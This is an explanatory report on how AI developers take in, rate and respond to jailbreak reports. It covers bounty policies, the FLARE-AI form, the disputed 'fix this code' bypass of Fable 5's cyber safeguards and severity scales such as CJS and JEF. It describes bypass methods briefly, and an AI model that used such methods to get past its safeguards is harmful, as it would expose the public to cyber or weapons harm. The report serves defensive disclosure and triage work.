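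When Anthropic reports flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and after 45 days for the rest, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. It sets no such deadline for bugs that researchers report to Anthropic, and asks them to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they may publish. Models are harder to repair than ordinary software, so the same deadlines might be wrong for jailbreaks, but that doesn't rule out setting different ones.

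Developers also restrict who may report, because checking reports takes time. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing by only a few words in the prompt could flood a reporting system. AI tools can now write reports, and Anthropic closes AI-written reports if the flaws they describe turn out to be false or merely theoretical. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, advises companies to decide how they will take in AI findings before the volume of submissions forces them to.

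A company can limit the volume of reports by vetting applicants or by demanding better proof. OpenAI, for example, accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some real dangers. If an injection works 30% of the time and an attacker sends it to ten people, the chance that it hijacks at least one of their agents is about 97% (1 minus 0.7 to the power of 10, if the attempts are independent). A company could accept reports of such injections and still require a measured success rate. Neither method requires permanent silence from the people who pass.

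### Legal protection for people who test models

To find her jailbreak, the researcher had to ask for forbidden information, which breaks most developers' usage rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models. The promise may therefore not cover the jailbreaks that the company invites people to report by email. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, and the promise contains nothing about closing accounts. OpenAI's 2024 bug bounty terms were clearer. They excluded problems with model behaviour from rewards but explicitly extended safe harbour to people who studied them.

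In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that every developer publish rules of engagement, which state what testers may and may not do, and take legal action only if there is evidence that a tester broke them. The company would then have to show that a researcher violated a specific rule, whereas Anthropic's wording leaves her dependent on the company's own judgement of her good faith. Their article summarises a 2025 paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which they wrote with 32 other specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy.

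Ordinary terms of service can hinder even careful research. Longpre and Appel give the example of bans on "automatic data collection". A researcher who uses a script to run her jailbreak 300 times and measure how often it works might violate such a ban, even though the developer needs that measurement.

Rules of engagement can also help a company tell researchers from attackers. Anthropic requires participants in its bug bounty to open their accounts with a special email address and to label their requests with their user name. It could ask the same of people who test its models for jailbreaks.

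Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports and to stay in contact with the people who send them while staff reproduce and repair the flaw. They point out that an ordinary email address does neither well. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, bounties that cover safety problems as well as security ones, and a central body to forward reports.

### What a good report contains

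Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that uses a standard form. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime.

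A complete report has up to 30 fields, six of which are always required. The table shows the main fields, with invented entries for the researcher's jailbreak. The first six rows are the required fields.

| Field | Example entry | Use to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | An email address | Asking questions, agreeing on a publication date |
| System | Model name and version, extended thinking on, reached through the API | Testing the same configuration |
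| Time | 3 October 2026, 14:20 | Checking whether the safeguards have changed since |
| Type of flaw | Jailbreak, open to malicious use, no known harm yet | Choosing the right team |
| Description | A translation exercise gets the model to answer forbidden biology questions | Understanding the method |
| Impact | Possible physical harm to the public | Judging urgency |
| Session identifiers | Codes for three conversations | Finding the conversations in the logs |
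| Steps to reproduce | Every prompt, in order, with settings | Confirming the report |
| Success rate | 41 of 60 attempts, across 12 questions | Telling a reliable method from a lucky one |
| Policy violated | The ban on help with weapons | Settling whether the answer was forbidden |
| Evidence | Redacted screenshots, each with a caption | Judging how dangerous the answers are |
| Publication | Not yet public; wants to publish in 90 days | Setting priorities |

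Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact version of the model and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, since the same model may run on the developer's website, through its programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most existing forms have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how it was accessed. Companies that receive reports also consider it critical to know whether a flaw is already public, but only Google and CERT/CC ask.

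The sample report that Longpre and colleagues printed shows how easily errors can enter a report. It describes a way to copy part of a model by querying it and lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system, but the results it describes come from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It also records real-world harm, although the person who found the flaw did so through testing. Someone still has to check the entries, even when a form requires them.

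FLARE-AI's optional fields include the steps to reproduce a flaw. In the 2025 version of the standard report, Longpre and Appel required those steps. Anthropic pays for a bug only if the report is detailed enough for staff to reproduce it. If a researcher fills in only the required fields, the developer may therefore not act on her report.

### How FLARE-AI was designed and tested

Longpre and colleagues first compared twelve existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, incident databases and security organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers didn't know these systems existed, including those run by OpenAI and Anthropic.

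Between June and August 2025, the team showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more information. The team compromised by requiring little information and showing further questions only when they applied.

Security researchers also used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They ran into unclear terms, questions with no "unknown" option, and no place to explain an uploaded file, and the team fixed these problems. These trials are decent evidence that people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the form brings in more reports, speeds up triage or gets more flaws fixed.

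A contest at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference offers some evidence that outsiders can meet a higher standard. Participants received a description of what the model should and shouldn't do and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes over whether a report was valid. The organisers could set the rules in advance, which is harder for a company whose product millions of people use in unexpected ways.

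FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, which avoids creating a central archive of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. A person reporting a jailbreak can download the finished report and send it herself, or choose developers and other organisations, including CERT/CC, to receive it. She controls who learns about the jailbreak, but FLARE-AI doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

### Advice from the British agencies

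Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have published advice for companies that want to run such programmes. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far software security methods can help with AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the advice draws on the NCSC's research and on AISI's work evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. The advice is therefore based on the judgement of experienced testers, not on a comparison of programmes that did and didn't follow it.

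The agencies recommend defining the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. OpenAI does this well by asking for one prompt that gets its model to answer five set questions, though this scope leaves out much else. Companies should also review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. Otherwise they will presumably spend time and bounty money on problems their own staff could have found.

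Reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The agencies suggest giving each report a unique identifier and providing tools for copying and sharing attacks. Google's thumbs-down button doesn't meet this standard, and neither does an email address that sends only automated replies.

The NCSC and AISI welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, but warned that triaging reports can take a lot of effort and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. A company without good basic security practices may mishandle even an excellent report. The agencies left open how public such programmes should be and what incentives participants need. Anthropic's cyber programme could help answer both questions, since it offers researchers the freedom to publish instead of money, but only if the company reveals how many useful reports it receives.

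## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

A developer that accepts jailbreak reports from anyone will soon have more than its staff can handle at once. One report may describe a way to make the model swear, and the next a way to make it write ransomware, so someone has to decide which to handle first. Fixing every trivial jailbreak would also make the product worse for users, because a classifier strict enough to stop a jailbreak usually blocks some harmless requests too.

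In ordinary software, triage usually starts from a CVSS score, but CVSS suits jailbreaks poorly. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, which tells staff little about a jailbreak because the attacker is normally a customer with ordinary access to the model. As a result, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), developers have no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments have none for when to step in. Anthropic wrote this after a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak had kept its newest public model offline for almost three weeks.

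### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against this use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use it for defensive work.

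Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review their report, and *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) recounts her description of it. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to "review the code for security issues", but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws in someone else's program.

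The finding reached the US government. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the government had used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

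On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. On the day of the order, it described the results it had seen as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported a fuller test in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

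About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that models like Mythos are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris, who signed the letter, denied that the request was a bypass at all. Defenders need to be able to ask an AI system to fix bugs, and she thinks no other use of AI matters more to them.

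Anthropic's test is good evidence about the flaws Amazon reported but weaker evidence about the technique, because the comparison Anthropic described covers only what was in the report. Amazon's researchers used code whose vulnerabilities were already known. On harder code, the same three words might have led Fable 5 to flaws that Haiku would miss. Ruling that out would require trying the technique on much more difficult targets and comparing the models again.

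David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave a more alarming account. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks thought it hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious.

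Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds the claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told the channel that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

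The government has said little publicly about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). The order cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order didn't explain what such users could do with the models.

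The White House may have had another reason for the order. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says the officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the order, even a perfect jailbreak rating would have addressed only part of the dispute.

The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon found. Neither Sacks nor the officials who spoke to Fox Business demonstrated that the technique reached the model's most dangerous abilities. But the government's alarm is understandable. By Anthropic's own description, the safeguards kept an exceptionally capable hacking system away from the public. A company that both sides trusted had reported a way around them, and there was no agreed test that officials could have used to determine quickly how much the bypass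 exposed.

The lifting of the export controls doesn't settle the argument either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributing the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, so the risk had changed between 12 June and late June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

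### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three broad groups. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside that margin. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to give one specific kind of dangerous help. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious group.

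A finer scale, Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), followed within days. Mitchell (2026) reported it on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic describes CJS as an early draft and has been working on it with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose researchers had found the disputed jailbreak.

Under CJS, a rater scores each jailbreak on four axes. The first is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools such as scanners, public exploit kits and other AI models. The top score on its scale of 0 to 4 means the model produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model lists fifty suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs expert judgement to pick out those three.

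The second axis, breadth, measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponisation rates how little effort someone who knows a jailbreak needs to run an attack with it. This covers skill with language models but not hacking skill, which is rated under capability gain. A jailbreak that works on the first try with a single prompt therefore scores high, even if only an experienced hacker could use the answer.

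The last axis is discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique receives the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a level.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
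| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and records CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known the jailbreak is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the rater may raise but never lower. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, when a fix is not likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes significantly worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

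Amazon's technique is a useful test of the draft. It takes three ordinary words and no special skill, so it would score high on ease of weaponisation. On Anthropic's account, it would still be rated CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero. On the officials' account, it gives an attacker the full abilities of the world's best hacking model, which would mean a capability gain of 4, great breadth and probably a critical rating. If both sides had used CJS in June, they would still have disagreed, but about what an attacker could do with the jailbroken Fable 5 that wasn't already possible with GPT-5.5, which people can test.

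A rating also helps a company or government choose a proportionate response. CNAS lists possible interventions in order of severity, from patching the jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more widely and checking users' identity, to cutting off public access. The dispute in June ended with public access being cut off, over a finding that Anthropic would have put at the bottom of its scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

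### The same jailbreak at different dates

Capability gain depends on what else is available, so it changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and affected a logging component used by a huge number of programs.

If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The jailbreak would have scored 0 for breadth if it worked only on that one flaw, and 0 for discoverability if a trusted researcher had reported it privately. The total might then have been modest, but the rater could still have put the jailbreak near the top, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies raising the level.

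Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak provides no gain and the finding is rated CJS-0.

A software flaw is often most dangerous just after it becomes public, but the jailbreak gives attackers little extra at that point because they can learn about the flaw from the public notice. CVSS rates the flaw in the logging component, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds, so a company could reasonably treat the flaw as an emergency and the jailbreak as trivial on the same day.

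A CJS level therefore needs a date. A level that was right in March may be too high by September if other tools have caught up, or too low if the technique turns out to work on a newer and more capable model.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as a rough analogue of CVSS. Like CJS, the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

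The Forum's document has four components, which closely resemble Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware calls the two "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that Anthropic had influenced the Forum's. The table compares how the two documents define the ends of each scale.

| Component | Anthropic's draft, lowest and highest | Forum, score of 0 | Forum, score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools; expert-level output with severe consequences | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
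| Breadth, or scope | A single vulnerability; many targets or types of attack | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesign |
| Ease of use in an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries; one prompt, or success on the first or second try | Knowledgeable people have to steer it | A novice can automate a task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or kept confidential; already public | Very costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

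The Forum groups the first two components as severity and the other two as likelihood, then adds them to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how far the other components can lower or raise the rating. Without these limits, a secret jailbreak that only experts can operate, but that unlocks all of the model's capabilities, would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 6. A well-known trick that gives a novice slight help with one task would score 1 + 0 + 3 + 3 = 7, so a team fixing the highest scores first would start with the trick. Anthropic's draft imposes a limit of this kind only when the gain is zero, and otherwise relies on raters to notice such cases and raise the level.

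The Forum's example of zero gain is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy this service on the black market, so the jailbreak would score higher only if it produced a better attack than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still do harm. Developers should still deal with it, using their ordinary policies and the usual cybersecurity ratings.

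The two ends of the Forum's capability scale seem to measure different things. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, and a score of 3 on comparing it with a model that has no safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model could fit both descriptions. It would presumably score 0, given how much weight the Forum puts on existing alternatives, but this is worth clarifying before companies start using the framework.

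There is no agreed measure of breadth either. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A jailbreak could meet that test by extracting many kinds of malware but miss the Forum's top score for scope, which requires two unrelated kinds of cyber work.

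### A score that leaves out existing tools

0DIN, an AI security group that collects jailbreak techniques, built an earlier system called the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* compares its purpose to that of CVSS. JEF produces a number from 0 to 10 and makes no comparison with what attackers already have. The formula is:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

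BV is the share of AI companies affected, and BM is the share of models affected. RT is the share of test topics to which the technique can be adapted. FD, for fidelity, is how much of the forbidden material the model's answers contain.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores an example jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and gets answers with an average fidelity of 80%. The weighted terms are 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for companies, 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 for models, 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.2 for subjects and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for fidelity. They add up to 0.695, which gives a score of 6.95.

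Two invented cases show how much JEF differs from CJS. In the first, a jailbreak works on only one company's model and only for questions about a single pathogen, but the answers are complete. JEF sets RT to 0 when a technique doesn't carry over to other subjects, so the score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65. In the second, a jailbreak gets all ten models from all five companies to reproduce song lyrics and recipes for common illegal drugs, at 80% fidelity and for two subjects out of three. It scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 8.4, even if anyone could find the same material with a search engine. A rater who cared about capability gain would probably rate the first jailbreak as more severe.

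JEF has the advantage that its inputs are counts and measurements, so two people who run the same tests should get nearly the same number. Two CJS raters may well differ on whether a model's output "significantly accelerates" an expert. JEF also helps in deciding how many companies to warn. It seems better suited to measuring how far a technique spreads than how dangerous it is.

If a technique works on every company's models, its JEF score goes up. But its capability gain under CJS could go down, because each company could point out that attackers can get the same help from its competitors.

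### Who sets the baseline?

Severity ratings under CJS and the Forum's framework depend on the baseline, the tools that an attacker is assumed to have already. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of a baseline an open question that might benefit from a common approach across the industry. The new framework gives every company the same scale, but raters still have to decide which tools to include in the baseline.

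The case for measuring severity against existing tools is strong. A response team has limited time, and blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer from another model. Blocking it also inconveniences defenders. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its classifiers, which should stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but mostly let it find the rest.

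However, some of the alternatives are available only because other companies protect their models badly. The FAR.AI tests found universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Finding a working one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search never succeeded on Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of finding one that way is above $14,200. A failed search doesn't prove that a model has no universal jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

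If the baseline includes whatever an attacker can get out of Grok for $58, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help has no capability gain. The least careful company would in effect set the standard for the others. If two equally capable models are both badly protected, each company could cite the other's model to rate its own jailbreaks at zero, and neither would have a reason to fix them.

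One solution would be to count as alternatives only the help that tools give without a jailbreak, plus whatever nobody can withdraw, such as published model weights. Anthropic first defended Fable 5 this way, saying that other models found Amazon's vulnerabilities without a bypass. This stricter rule would make companies spend some effort blocking help that determined attackers could find elsewhere, but it would stop companies from using each other's neglect to excuse their own. The Forum seems to have chosen differently, since the alternatives in its website-flooding example include models with fewer safeguards.

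A moving baseline also makes slow change harder to see. If every company's models become better at hacking at the same pace, jailbreaks of any one of them may keep scoring zero while the help available to attackers keeps growing. A jailbreak rated zero in 2028 could provide help that would have earned the top score in 2026. This doesn't matter much for deciding what to fix now, but it makes the ratings a poor record of whether AI has become more dangerous. Somebody would have to track that separately, against a fixed baseline.

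### Who does the grading?

In June Anthropic judged the severity of a jailbreak in its own product. In July it published a draft severity scale whose first step applies the argument it had just used to defend itself. The argument may still be right, and Anthropic invited criticism of the draft. But a low score can spare a company an expensive repair, bad press or a government order, which is an obvious reason not to leave the scoring to the company alone.

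The newsletter Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust a framework owned by the companies it rates. It suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several government agencies also have representatives there, so the developers would still have a say in the framework without controlling it.

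CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, and rate it on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Testing many models is a good way to establish a baseline. A government agency has no product to protect, but it may have other interests. At the time of the Fable 5 order, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in a dispute over autonomous weapons. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told the news site Axios that hiring Moussouris may have made matters worse, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". S&P Global reports that Kessler said the order went through no interagency review and didn't need one. A company might reasonably fear that officials who work this way would rate its jailbreaks according to how they felt about the company.

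It would probably be best for the developer to give a provisional rating, because it has the logs and can start within minutes, and for an outside grader to repeat the comparison with other tools whenever the rating is disputed. The developer would have to share the prompts and results with that grader. Anthropic's rule that a level may go up but not down would be more useful here, since the outside grader could use it to correct a rating that was too lenient, but the draft doesn't specify who may raise a level.

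### What a cyber scale misses in biology

CJS and the Forum's framework leave out jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, and a new list of examples would not be enough to extend them to cover such jailbreaks.

The main problem is measuring capability gain. In cybersecurity, Anthropic could give Amazon's code to eight other models and see whether they found the same flaws. The equivalent test for a pathogen would have people follow each model's instructions to the end, which nobody can do safely. Experts can read the answers and estimate how much they add to textbooks and published papers, but that estimate will be far less certain. The uncertainty matters more because a score of zero for capability gain ends the process.

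A jailbreak's CJS rating also depends on whether it helps experts "and not only novices". This makes sense for hacking, where novices can already download ready-made tools. In biology, the greater worry is often help to novices, because relatively few people have the skills to make a dangerous pathogen. A model that let many more people attempt it would be alarming even if it didn't help specialists.

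Scoring breadth is also a problem in biology. A hacking technique that works on only one vulnerability becomes much less useful once that vulnerability is patched, so a score of 0 is reasonable. A jailbreak that yields reliable instructions for one pathogen is equally narrow, but one pathogen may be enough to cause serious harm, and the developer can't take the instructions back once someone has copied them. A rater could raise the level using Anthropic's provision for a single very dangerous output, but that exception would apply so often in biology that it should probably be part of the basic score.

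Some existing measures cover these subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules that score how much forbidden content a model gives out about chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and illegal drugs. FAR.AI's tests include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, and hacking. But JEF measures how complete an answer is, not how much it adds, and FAR.AI's leaderboard compares how hard different models are to jailbreak. Neither gives a response team the equivalent of a CJS level for a single biological jailbreak.

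### When narrow findings add up

A cyberattack usually has several stages. The attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit, gets into a network, moves to more valuable machines and copies the data. Suppose five people report jailbreaks that each work for only one of these stages but together cover all five. Each jailbreak would get a low score for breadth, and some might get zero for capability gain because existing tools handle that stage equally well. An attacker who collected all five could have a single model carry out the whole attack, and the capability gain might be considerable even if none of the parts was new.

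Anthropic partly anticipates this by allowing a higher severity level for findings that are worse in combination. But this provision conflicts with Anthropic's stopping rule if raters stop assessing each report as soon as they rate its capability gain at zero. A simple remedy would be to keep the zero-rated reports and periodically score them together. Usually only the developer can do this, because no one else has all the reports, and researchers who have signed NDAs may not be able to compare findings.

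The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the product built around the model. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that is far more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. A rating of the jailbreak alone misses this difference. CVSS has had the same weakness for years, because its base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. CISA has now replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method that includes such circumstances. Companies that build on an AI model would likewise have to adjust the developer's rating for what their own system can do, but Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

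CNAS's depth axis distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single question and answer from those that last through a conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. A jailbreak's depth can increase after it is first found. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A severity rating based only on the first version would have been too low by the end of the week.

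## What a standing response team does

A severity rating is useful only if someone reads the report, tests the jailbreak and has the authority to act on the result, possibly outside working hours. In ordinary software, a vendor's product security incident response team (PSIRT) handles flaws in the product, and a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) handles network intrusions. A company that trains and runs its own AI models may need both for a single incident, along with people who understand why the model behaves as it does.

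### From the first email to the review

Suppose the researcher who found the universal jailbreak for pathogen questions emails a developer at 1 a.m. on a Sunday. Other people may already have found the same technique.

A standing response team needs someone available at all hours to read incoming reports. In June, Anthropic promised a round-the-clock team to monitor its "key jailbreak submission channels", but it didn't say which channels those are, so a researcher can't be sure that anyone checks the email address for jailbreak reports on a Sunday.

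The person on duty tries to reproduce the jailbreak several times on the same model version with the same settings, because it may work only occasionally. They then give it a provisional severity rating. Microsoft warns, in an account of how its security staff respond to AI incidents, that a rating system can guide this judgement but can't replace it. Wrong medical information is a more serious problem than wrong trivia, even if the technical failure is the same. Microsoft also thinks security teams need new categories of harm. Traditional ones cover stolen, altered or unavailable data, so a report about dangerous instructions ends up under "other", where a pattern is easy to miss.

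Microsoft recommends then putting one person in charge of responding to the report. This incident commander takes advice from specialists and needn't be the best engineer involved. The commander's first job is containment, which means limiting the harm before anyone fully understands the cause, for example by disabling a feature, adding a filter or slowing down access.

The right response depends on the product. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, suggests stricter filters for a plain chatbot. The team might wipe the memory of an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, or switch off an agent's tools.

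The two guides differ on what to do first. Microsoft advises stopping the harm at once and investigating at the same time. The coalition advises copying the evidence, including the model's weights and any databases it uses, before containing the problem, because a hasty fix can destroy it. But an attacker can keep using the jailbreak while staff make copies. A company can avoid most of this conflict by setting up automatic recording of the important evidence in advance.

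Repair usually takes longer than containment, and Microsoft divides the work into stages. In the first hour, the team tries to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for the wider pattern and extends the blocks to thousands of related items, mostly with automated tools. Lasting changes to the classifier or the model come later. The team keeps monitoring after each stage because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try.

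Meanwhile, the researcher needs a reply, and affected customers may need a warning. Microsoft finds that people tolerate problems better than uncertainty about whether anyone is in control. It advises teams to say what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each.

The coalition wants the team to hold a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Everyone involved reconstructs the timeline without assigning blame, and each resulting task gets an owner and a deadline. Without a deadline, the tasks can easily go undone.

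### The skills an AI team adds

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which set up CERT/CC after the Morris worm, also created the first response team specifically for AI. *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* announced the team, AISIRT, in 2023. Its task was to coordinate experts from across the university, respond to threats involving AI, and research better ways of handling them.

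AISIRT became fully operational in October 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It concentrates on systems that defence and national security organisations use. Besides responding to incidents, it develops tools for finding vulnerabilities, a process for managing them, and a service that tracks developments in AI security. Its staff include network engineers, database administrators, AI specialists and threat researchers. The team lead must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected.

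At a security conference in 2024, two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the team's first six months. Their main lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". The team had found vulnerabilities throughout AI systems, and the two leaders thought established security processes were a sound basis for handling them. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and good tools for finding the vulnerabilities didn't exist yet. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change. These were early impressions from a team that worked mainly with defence organisations, so they may not apply to a company with millions of chatbot users.

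AISIRT takes reports through CERT/CC's ordinary form, so researchers can report flaws in AI systems in the same place as other software bugs. Like CERT/CC, AISIRT can analyse a report and bring the right people together, but it can't add a filter to a company's chatbot, so the developer needs its own team to make that kind of change.

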